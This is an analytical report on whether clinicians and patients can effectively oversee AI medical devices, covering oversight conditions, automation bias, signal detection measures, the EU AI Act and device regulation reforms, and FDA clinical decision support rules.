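# Whether human oversight of AI medical devices works when users cannot judge or report faulty outputs

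## What a person needs in order to oversee a medical device

Human oversight of an AI medical device means that a person, usually a clinician or a patient, monitors the device's outputs and corrects or stops it when it is wrong. Regulators in Europe and the United States rely on this safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight works only if the person can tell whether an output is wrong.

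Sometimes nobody at the bedside can tell that a device is performing poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, includes the case of a model already in clinical use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent test, its area under the curve was 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the patient with sepsis about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Routine use had not revealed this weakness. A clinician cannot see it in one patient's score, only by comparing many scores with what later happened to the patients.

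### Devices that write their answers

Under both the European Union's Medical Device Regulation and the United States' Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, or for certain related purposes. American law exempts some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or preventive care.

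The user of a device is the health professional or lay person who operates it or relies on it. The overseer is the person who is supposed to notice and stop its faulty outputs. In medicine the user is often also the overseer, though a hospital can appoint someone else for the task. The hospital is typically the deployer, the AI Act's term for the body with authority over the system's use.

Earlier medical AI mostly chose from a fixed set of answers. The ultrasound models reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) are typical, and many of them classify a thyroid lump as benign or malignant. Two possible answers are fairly simple to score, and one such model reached an area under the curve of 0.92, against 0.84 for radiologists. Generative systems instead produce new text, speech or images. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues,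 2026) lists text, images, code and summaries of mixed data among their products. There is no complete list of the ways a page of text can be wrong. For example, it can leave out an allergy, invent a symptom, or attach the right finding to the wrong side of the body.

A faulty output is one that is wrong for this patient or this user, even if it looks plausible. Plausibility matters because people check outputs by looking for cues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search in which a cue must be available to the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. A blank screen or a body temperature of 400 degrees is itself a cue. But if a drafted letter states in good clinical English that a patient tolerates penicillin, and the patient's record lists an allergy, nothing in the sentence reveals the error. The clinician has to open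 the record to find the cue.

Sánchez points out that a laboratory analyser supplies data for the clinician to interpret, whereas AI systems supply interpretations. This creates a further difficulty, because the clinician now has to judge an existing interpretation instead of making one. These arguments concern where the cues lie. How much harder fluent errors are to catch has to be tested by experiment, and studies of physicians who receive wrong advice from a language model provide some rates.

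### Four conditions for oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it and the person can carry out that action, knows that the risk is there and what would help, and wants to help. They treat these four requirements as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for an overseer to be effective.

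Causal power means that the overseer's actions can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, as does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option, such as a costly halt to a production line, still counts as a real one. Epistemic access means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what might go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through, which rules out people who are badly short of sleep or whose task is so dull that no normal person could stay focused on it. Fitting intentions means that the overseer is trying to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

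For medical devices these requirements come down to four practical conditions:

1. The overseer can notice the fault.
2. The overseer can stop or override the output in time.
3. The overseer can tell someone who is able to get the device fixed.
4. That someone acts on what they hear.

To notice a faulty output, an overseer needs epistemic access and enough self-control to keep looking. They also need causal power to stop it, which time pressure can remove. If they have only a split second to overwrite an output, they may know exactly what is wrong and still be too late.

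Sterz and colleagues do not list reporting and response as separate requirements, but both follow from what causal power means when a fault repeats. A physician who corrects one letter protects one patient, while the same model goes on writing letters for others. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report in front of them. In the systemic layer, developers look across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer might use patients' complaints to insist on retraining. An overseer who meets a risk they cannot deal with alone passes it on. If nobody reads the message, the overseer has a pseudo-option in the sense above, because Sterz and colleagues also apply the term to settings where a person's actions are ignored by default.

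An incident report is a formal message that tells the manufacturer or regulator about a device fault or a harm. To send one, a person must be able to communicate as well as willing to report. A speech neuroprosthesis is an implanted device that turns brain activity during attempted or imagined speech into text or a synthetic voice, and a person who depends on one may have to use it to report a problem with it.

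Fitting intentions affect all four conditions at once, and ordinary working arrangements can undermine them. Sterz and colleagues observe that clinicians who must justify every override in writing may let a doubtful output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) addresses the same four requirements for people who design such jobs. It acknowledges that design cannot keep out people with conflicting interests, but argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

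One existing device, automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions, though it does not use generative AI. A sensor tracks glucose, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump adjusts the background insulin, often while the patient sleeps. Gaube and colleagues treat the patient as the main real-time overseer. The sensor sometimes reads falsely low, but a patient who is awake can compare the reading with how they feel, check it with a finger-prick test, and then override the dose or switch the automation off. The pump logs these events, so nobody has to write a report. Clinicians study the logs and change the settings, and the manufacturer can issue new firmware.

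The patient's ability to oversee the device depends largely on the fingerstick, which provides independent evidence, meaning information about the right answer that an overseer can get without the device. The pump's alarms are useful, but they use the same sensor as the device and fail when it does. Even with both, automation can make patients less vigilant or mask the symptoms that would have warned them, and a sleeping patient cannot oversee the device until an alarm sounds.

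Many users of generative systems have no independent check comparable to a fingerstick. A lay person reading a chatbot's account of their rash may have only a second chatbot to check it against. Clinicians can draw on the patient's record, the examination and their training, but it matters whether they do so before seeing the system's output. Sterz and colleagues review evidence that seeing the output first anchors a person's judgement and draws their attention to whatever agrees with it. A physician's opinion is therefore better independent evidence if they formed it before reading the output.

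### The case against relying on people

A person may formally meet every condition for oversight and still let faulty outputs through. The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two forms of it. In errors of omission, people fail to act because the system raised no alert. In errors of commission, they follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it in front of them. When a system is nearly always right, as Sterz and colleagues note, it is rational to spend one's attention elsewhere, so the bias is not simply laziness, and a long run without bad consequences strengthens the habit. People may therefore oversee a more reliable device less carefully.

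Green surveyed 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government and compared their assumptions with research on how people behave. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police officers in London checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its output, the usual remedy, did not help and sometimes increased trust in outputs that were wrong. Green argues that requiring a human reviewer makes a poor system look safe enough to buy, and shifts blame for its failures from the people who built and chose it to the reviewer.

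These findings carry over only partly to medicine. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people's future conduct, and a judge can't check at the time whether a defendant will offend again, whereas a clinician who doubts a drafted allergy entry can look it up. Green also acknowledges an exception in his own field, a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County in the United States, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people who had met a system's mistakes during training became better at spotting them later, though they acknowledge that the results on improving oversight are mixed. People seem to fail at oversight in many settings and succeed in some, and access to independent evidence is plausibly part of the difference.

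Green's demand about the burden of proof does carry over. He would require an agency to show, with evidence, that its human reviewers can do the job before it relies on them, and to submit that evidence for public approval. Tambone and colleagues make a similar argument from medical ethics, in a conceptual paper without measurements. They argue that oversight requires competence and independent judgement, and that having a human in the loop is not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

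According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who could not have recognised a fault is therefore not morally to blame for missing it, though Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one. People's own perceptions seem to fit this account. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how overseers see their position, but not about how many faults they would have caught.

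### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how the conditions interact. A device produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. The user notices 30 of the faulty outputs and stops 27 of them. The other 3 still get through, perhaps because a message had already gone out. The 20 faulty outputs that the user never noticed also get through, so 23 reach patients. The user reports 3 faults and also rejects 38 of the 950 correct outputs.

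The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer notices, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. A false alarm is a correct output that the overseer rejects. Here the overseer rejects 38, or 4% of the correct outputs.

Noticing faults comes before everything else in oversight, because users cannot deliberately stop or report a fault they have not seen. Suppose a user notices 30 of 50 faulty outputs and stops 27 of them, so 23 reach patients. If the user noticed 45 and still stopped nine in ten of those, only 9 or 10 would reach patients. If the user still noticed only 30 but stopped every one of them, 20 would reach patients.

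Easier reporting raises the number of faults reported above 3 in this batch of 1,000. This doesn't protect any of the patients in the batch, but the manufacturer learns of more faults. A manufacturer that used reports to measure the fault rate would put it at 3 in 1,000, when the true rate is 50 in 1,000.

If the manufacturer acts on the reports, the next batch can contain fewer than 50 faulty outputs. Suppose one recurring fault accounts for 10 of the 50, one of the three reports describes it, and the manufacturer removes it. About 18 faulty outputs in the next 1,000 would then reach patients, even if the user is no more alert than before. To get the same improvement from vigilance alone, the user would have to notice 35 faulty outputs instead of 30 in every batch from then on.

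The user has overridden the device 65 times, stopping 27 faulty outputs and rejecting 38 correct ones. Quite different users could produce the same total, even though it may look like diligent oversight to a hospital manager.

| User (all invented) | Faulty outputs stopped | Correct outputs rejected | Total overrides | Faulty outputs reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 27 | 38 | 65 | 23 |
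| One who catches every fault | 50 | 15 | 65 | 0 |
| One who rejects outputs at random | about 3 | about 62 | 65 | about 47 |

Green cites official guidance warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as fully automated. All three users meet that standard equally well, including the one who in effect overrides at random. Rejecting a correct output also takes time at least, and it harms the patient if the clinician replaces the output with something worse.

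### Ability and suspicion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about judgements made on imperfect evidence, helps distinguish the users in the table. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs, with the fault as the signal. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error given what they have perceived. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, plain accuracy tends to mix the two up. An override count also mixes them up.

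In the standard form of the theory, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the user in the example, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.04) is −1.75, so *d′* is 2.0. Someone guessing at random would have a *d′* of zero. The response bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is 0.75 here. A positive value means the person is reluctant to call an output faulty.

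Suppose the hospital tells this user to be more suspicious, and *c* falls to zero while sensitivity stays the same. The user now notices about 42 of the 50 faults, but also rejects about 150 correct outputs, up from 38. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm, which differs between a drafted appointment reminder and a chemotherapy dose. To raise sensitivity, the hospital would have to supply something that helps the user tell right from wrong outputs, such as independent evidence, training, or enough time to read. Automation bias can affect either sensitivity or the criterion. A clinician who skims loses sensitivity, while one who sees the problem but hesitates to contradict the machine has a strict criterion. A warning label may help the second clinician more than the first.

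All of these calculations use the number 50, which nobody knows in live use because the hospital sees the overrides and reports but not the faults that everyone missed. One way to estimate a detection rate is to put errors into outputs on purpose and measure how many of them users notice. The tester has to remove these planted errors before they can reach a patient. If a user notices 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but with so small a sample the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%, so a useful figure takes many more trials. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since crude blunders are easier to notice and would make the estimate too high.

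The effort needed to test human oversight is a real obstacle. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a great deal of effort across the many settings where people oversee AI. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has appointed an overseer and that the reject button works, but it can't show whether the overseer detects 60% of faulty outputs or 6%.

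## The European Union's human oversight rule for medical AI

Two European laws apply to AI medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, covers devices of every kind. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements, including human oversight, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An AI device is high-risk if its manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI devices, although some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not be covered. Software that is not a medical device, which may include some note-taking tools, does not become high-risk under this rule.

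Device manufacturers do not have to follow the oversight rule yet. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, set the rule's starting date for devices at 2 August 2028. A reform now before the European Parliament could exempt devices before then. The rule's wording still matters because those debating the reform mostly agree that human oversight should remain in some form.

### What the overseer should be able to do

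Article 14 of the AI Act binds the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. For a medical device, this is usually the manufacturer. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the current text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

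Oversight is meant mainly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 9, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls, information and training for what is left. This order is sensible, but it leaves the overseer with errors that the manufacturer's tests missed or its engineers could not fix, which are unlikely to be easy to catch.

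Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list begins with understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so as to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The manufacturer can supply general knowledge of a device's limits, and Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Detecting an anomaly is a different ability, because it requires judging individual outputs. A clinician who has read that a drafting tool makes a mistake in one letter out of twenty still does not know which letter is wrong. The word "anomaly" also describes a visible device failure better than a fluent letter with a false allergy entry.

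Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Clinicians can be aware of the bias and still fail to resist it, yet a manufacturer could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. Such a warning may also make clinicians more suspicious of outputs without making them better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. Because the rule says "remain", clinicians have to keep the bias in mind even after hundreds of good drafts.

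The clause on correct interpretation suits older medical AI better than generative systems. Reading a sepsis score takes skill, because a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of sepsis only if the manufacturer has calibrated it that way. A generated sentence about an allergy needs hardly any interpretation, and a doctor can understand it completely without knowing that it is false. The clause refers to "interpretation tools and methods", but explanations of an algorithm's output did not help in the research Green reviewed.

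The law requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software designers know how to provide this ability, but it is of little use unless the requirements in the earlier clauses are met. It also depends on conditions outside the manufacturer's control, such as whether the clinic's schedule leaves time to write a letter from scratch. Some outputs cannot be reversed, such as a message that the patient has already read and acted on.

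Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. A drafting tool is safe when switched off, because the clinician can write the letter by hand. An insulin pump needs a preset dose to fall back on when the patient switches the automation off. Someone who stops their speech neuroprosthesis may lose their quickest way of speaking.

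### Whether anyone has to prove it

Article 14 does not set a detection rate for any of these abilities or require a trial in which users face faulty outputs. The provider only has to make oversight possible, so it can claim to have complied whether or not anyone manages that oversight in practice.

The Act can be read more strictly. Article 11 requires technical documentation showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including that people can effectively oversee it. Article 9 requires providers to test the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, to ensure that it meets the same requirements. A manufacturer that has never watched a clinician use its device would struggle to demonstrate effective oversight, particularly if regulators judge "effective" by outcomes, as the European Data Protection Supervisor does.

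However, the AI Act does not set a measure of how well people oversee a device. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, so a hospital will learn how accurate the device is, but may not learn how often its staff notice its errors. Harmonised standards, which turn the general wording of EU product law into specifications that manufacturers can follow, could provide such a measure. The law firm Taylor Wessing cites the lack of these standards as one reason legislators postponed the duties.

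The last paragraph of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by their face or other bodily features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt. No equivalent rule applies to medical devices. Two people looking at the same output can make the same mistake, but the biometric rule does require someone to carry out a check, while the clauses that apply to medical devices require only that someone be able to.

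### The people a hospital assigns

Article 26 requires deployers, typically hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). This is the closest EU law comes to requiring that overseers actually have the abilities listed in Article 14. Competence and training help a person notice a fault, and authority lets them stop it. The article does not define support, which could mean time, staffing or a colleague to ask. All of these affect whether a tired clinician keeps looking.

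The rule also does not say how to judge whether a person is competent to oversee a given device. Hospitals remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A hospital's only evidence of competence might be a record that forty doctors attended a one-hour course.

The Omnibus also loosened a related duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support the development of that literacy, without having to guarantee any specific level in any individual. Article 26 is stricter and would presumably determine who may oversee a high-risk device, but a hospital could now cite Article 4 as a reason to train its staff lightly.

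Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act's obligations. This figure is self-reported and does not measure how well anyone at those hospitals would spot a wrong output. Dennstädt and colleagues expect that clinicians will need to understand a system's capabilities and likely errors before they can override it sensibly, and they advise hospitals to start training without waiting for enforcement. Deployers that breach their duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

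Deployers must also monitor the system. If it appears to present a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Monitoring could reveal a weakness like that of the sepsis model. However, Article 26 ties the monitoring to the manufacturer's instructions for use. If those instructions do not require the hospital to compare scores with what later happened to patients, the article does not clearly require it either.

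### Users, deployers and the patient at home

The Medical Device Regulation refers to a device's "user", while the AI Act refers to a system's "deployer". A user may be a health professional or a lay person without formal education in a relevant field of healthcare. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* notes that the Regulation gives users no regulatory duties. The AI Act does give deployers duties, though a deployer need not operate the system personally. In a hospital, the deployer is the institution rather than the individual professional, but in a small practice one doctor may be both user and deployer.

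A hospital doctor who approves a drafted letter is therefore a user under device law and probably an assigned overseer under the AI Act. Neither law gives the doctor a duty of their own, though professional rules and national law still apply. There is a good case for this arrangement, because the hospital decides how many letters a doctor has to approve in an hour, and a law that placed the duty on the doctor would invite the blame-shifting Green warned about.

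The arrangement works less well when no hospital is involved. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system in a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2 separately exempts such people from deployers' obligations. A patient who uses a device at home for their own health is therefore a user under device law but not a deployer under the AI Act. Who oversees the device then depends on how the patient obtained it.

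A clinic that supplies a home monitoring device and keeps control of its settings is plausibly the deployer, and it could assign a nurse to review the readings remotely. It might even assign the patient, because Article 26 refers to "natural persons" rather than staff. The clinic would then have to ensure that the patient had the necessary training and support, much as diabetes teams teach people to manage an insulin pump.

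When a patient buys an AI symptom checker that is a high-risk medical device, no one assigns an overseer or has to train one. The manufacturer must still design the product so that people can oversee it. But the detailed list in Article 14 describes how the provider must supply the system to "the deployer", and Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand. Read literally, both provisions depend on there being a deployer, and in this case there is none. A regulator might read them more generously and treat the patient as the person they are meant to equip. Either way, only the patient sees the output, so the patient becomes the overseer even though no one has decided that they are suited to the role.

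### What device law already requires of manufacturers

Device law comes closer to protecting this patient. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, which sets the general safety requirements for all devices, requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors. They must reduce as far as possible the risks from a device's ergonomic features and from the place where people will use it. They must also consider the intended users' knowledge, experience, education and training and, where applicable, their medical and physical conditions. Article 14 has no close equivalent to this last requirement, which matters for a user who has poor eyesight or cannot speak.

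Devices for lay people must meet further requirements. They must perform properly given lay users' skills and means, and despite expected variation in those users' technique and surroundings. The instructions must be easy for lay users to understand and apply. The manufacturer must reduce as far as possible the risk that these users mishandle the device or, if applicable, misinterpret its results. Where appropriate, the device must also let them verify that it is working as intended and warn them if it has failed to produce a valid result.

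The duty to reduce users' errors as far as possible is in one respect stricter than Article 14, because it concerns the errors users actually make. A duty to enable oversight can be met by making oversight possible, even if users don't exercise it well in practice. Under the stricter duty, a manufacturer with good evidence on how patients misread its product's answers would have to act to reduce those misreadings.

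These rules nevertheless address a different kind of fault. A use error is typically a mistake by the person, such as fitting a blood-pressure cuff too loosely, whereas Article 14 is about a person catching a mistake by the machine. The required warning works for the first kind, because a blood-pressure monitor can detect a loose cuff and display an error code. When a generative system gives a false account of a rash, its software detects no error, so nothing triggers a warning. A patient who believes the account has arguably not "misinterpreted" it, because they understood the text exactly as written. Annex I also has no general counterpart to Article 14's clauses on automation bias and on overriding an output, and because it is addressed to manufacturers, a hospital does not breach it by giving its overseers too little time.

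### In the AI Act, and perhaps out again

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI products covered by a law in Section A, such as the Medical Device Regulation, must meet the Act's requirements in full. For those covered by a law in Section B, only a few provisions apply, chiefly the rule that classifies them as high-risk and a group of articles near the end of the Act, and Articles 14 and 26 are not included. Moving a law from Section A to Section B would therefore leave its products classified as high-risk but remove most of the duties that come with that classification.

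The European Commission proposed this move for medical devices on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider reform to simplify device law, COM(2025) 1023. *Medical devices*, a briefing by the Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), explains that an evaluation found the existing rules caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices. For AI, the Commission argued that two parallel sets of rules could overlap and stifle innovation. Under the proposal, the Commission "may", where needed, set specific requirements for AI devices in place of the AI Act's, taking into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section contains Article 14. Article 26, which covers hospitals' duties, is in Section 3, so the proposal does not direct the Commission to consider those duties.

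Meanwhile, a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, was to amend the AI Act. The Commission had suggested only a delay for medical devices, but Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move them to Section B. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted devices to stay under both laws, and the deal of 7 May 2026 adopted its position. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

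Under the Omnibus, devices remain in Section A, and their high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The Commission can also now limit particular requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under authority given by a law. It must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027. It can limit a requirement only where device law already protects people at least as well, and only if overall protection does not fall. This power covers Article 14, but the Commission would have some difficulty showing equivalent protection there because device law contains so little on overriding outputs or on automation bias. The power does not cover Article 26.

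The reform of device law has since reopened the question. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană, a Romanian news outlet, reports that the committee supports removing requirements duplicated in the AI Act and device law, and wants the Commission to propose tailored rules for AI devices by delegated act. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote during its 14–17 December session. Its negotiators can then begin talks with the Council, which insisted on the opposite arrangement in May.

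### The argument over the move

MedTech Europe, the trade association of medical technology companies, has pressed for a single set of rules throughout. Its director for digital health, Olbrechts (2026), supported Parliament's March position in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, arguing that the risk from an AI component is inseparable from the device around it. Device law already requires a company that makes pathology software for detecting cancer to show that the software is clinically valid and to monitor it after sale. In his view, a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. He wants to keep human oversight, but would write AI requirements reflecting the AI Act's obligations into Annex I of the device regulation and have notified bodies assess them with the rest of the device. After the May deal, MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal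 lands* (2026) added that a second layer of obligations does not raise safety standards and may slow patients' access to new technology.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) opposes the move to Section B. It represents national medical associations, and so the profession that would do much of the overseeing. Its *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) would delete the move, on the grounds that it would stop the safeguards on human oversight, transparency and AI-specific risks such as bias and declining performance from applying. In response to the complaint about duplication, CPME says that Article 8 of the AI Act already lets manufacturers include the Act's tests and paperwork in the procedures they follow under device law. It would prefer more guidance and a stable law.

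Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, by the legal scholars van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu, opposed the same move in the Omnibus two days before Parliament's March vote. They argue that safeguards would depend on future acts with no guaranteed date or content, and that product safety law does not fully cover biased training data, opaque systems and unequal results across patient groups. They also argue that many risks arise when health professionals use a device, but device law puts no comparable duties on the institutions where they work, so clinicians would lack clear guidance on when to rely on AI and when to question it. Finally, they argue that the move would not remove the complexity, because regulators would have to rebuild the same safeguards in one sector's law after another.

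TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, made a similar argument to health ministers in September 2026. It said that if the AI Act's rules for devices fall away, the Commission will have to pass new legislation to restore rules that already exist, which it called the opposite of cutting bureaucracy. The argument holds even though the association's members have an interest in mandatory testing, just as MedTech Europe's members have an interest in less of it.

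The opponents' case on timing is weaker than it first appears. Van Kolfschooten and her co-authors wanted safeguards to apply immediately, but the AI Act's duties for devices were not due until August 2027 when they wrote, and are now due in August 2028. Keeping devices in the Act would not protect patients in 2026, but it would provide a fixed date, whereas the reform relies on delegated acts that the Commission has yet to write. Olbrechts accepts that this is a real risk, calls for clear application dates, and acknowledges that not every notified body has the expertise to assess AI. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden who broadly welcomes the reform, told Medical Device Network that the requirements of Article 14 are "completely needed" and should not be left in a prolonged hiatus.

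MedTech Europe's argument about duplication is convincing for much of what manufacturers do. Gilbert thinks responsible companies with a proper quality management system were already doing most of what the AI Act requires. It is less clear how far this extends to human oversight, and neither side offers evidence on how many faulty outputs overseers would catch under its preferred arrangement. Removing Article 14 would deprive patients of little protection at the bedside if manufacturers could satisfy it with a manual and a stop button, but of a good deal if notified bodies came to demand tests with real users.

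The argument that Article 26 duplicates device law does not work for hospitals, because device law has no general duty to assign competent overseers, train them and support them. Under the Commission's proposal, Article 26 would stop applying to devices. The health committee's request for oversight rules in health institutions would partly fill that gap, depending on what the delegated acts and the final law contain. Such rules would not help patients who use a device on their own, because no institution is involved.

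## The United States' test of whether a clinician can review the advice

The European Union requires human oversight of AI devices that its laws already regulate. In the United States, whether software is regulated as a device at all can depend on whether a clinician can check it. Clinical decision support software falls outside device regulation if, among other conditions, it lets the professional using it independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then does not examine the software before clinicians start using it.

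### Four criteria for leaving device regulation

Congress created this exemption in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's explanation of how it interprets the exemption, and like most FDA guidance it is not binding. As FDA (2026) sets out, software is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
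2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

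The first two criteria concern the data. A program that analyses a chest X-ray is a device, however well it explains its output, while a program that works from the radiologist's written findings may be exempt. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but FDA treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device.

The fourth criterion is whether the clinician can review the basis for the advice, and two of FDA's examples show how it can determine whether a program counts as a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both using a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The chemotherapy program gives the doctor the full study reports, the reasons for the ranking, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings from the drugs'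 labels, so FDA considers it exempt. FDA considers the depression program a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

The manufacturer of the depression program could therefore take it out of device regulation by supplying the missing information, without making the ranking any more accurate. This makes sense if doctors use the information to catch bad rankings, but if they don't, device law requires no other check. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer must have tested the system and declared its accuracy, even if the people overseeing it fail to catch its errors. An American manufacturer whose software meets all four criteria has no such duty under device law, so patients there have less protection when a doctor doesn't review the advice carefully.

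FDA does not ask for evidence that professionals catch errors. Its criterion refers to what the software is "intended" to enable, much as Article 14 of the AI Act refers to what overseers are "enabled" to do. FDA says developers "may need" to test usability in some cases, but it does not set a rate at which users must detect errors.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Many of the products it covers resemble reference books. One might list known interactions between two drugs, and another might remind a doctor that a patient is due for breast cancer screening. A doctor can look up the same facts elsewhere, and premarket review of every such tool would cost a lot and prevent few errors. The case weakens as software moves from retrieving facts to forming judgements, because the doctor can check less of its output elsewhere.

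FDA also defines "health care professional" broadly. The term includes anyone whom a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies to administer health care, such as nurses, pharmacists, dentists and clinical social workers. Although FDA asks manufacturers to name the intended user and supply information that user can understand, a licence does not show that someone can judge advice outside their specialty.

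Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers fails the third criterion and meets the definition of a device. The statute therefore contains no presumption that patients can review the basis for medical advice. FDA does not examine every such product, however, because under separate policies it chooses not to enforce device requirements for some lower-risk software.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

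FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA still holds that software giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the third criterion, because it directs the professional instead of supporting them. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means the product legally remains a device but FDA does not plan to enforce the device requirements against it.

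FDA's examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Another drafts a report summary from a radiologist's findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional should then review, revise and finalise. A generative system could do either job. FDA would continue to regulate the second program if it also analysed the image, or if it drew on information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

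Someone has to establish that only one option is appropriate. FDA's example of a diagnostic program allows a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software itself may be making that judgement. Its answer will look equally certain whether it dismissed the other diagnoses rightly or wrongly. A doctor shown only that answer has to think of the alternatives unaided, whereas a ranked list would at least be a reminder that there are others.

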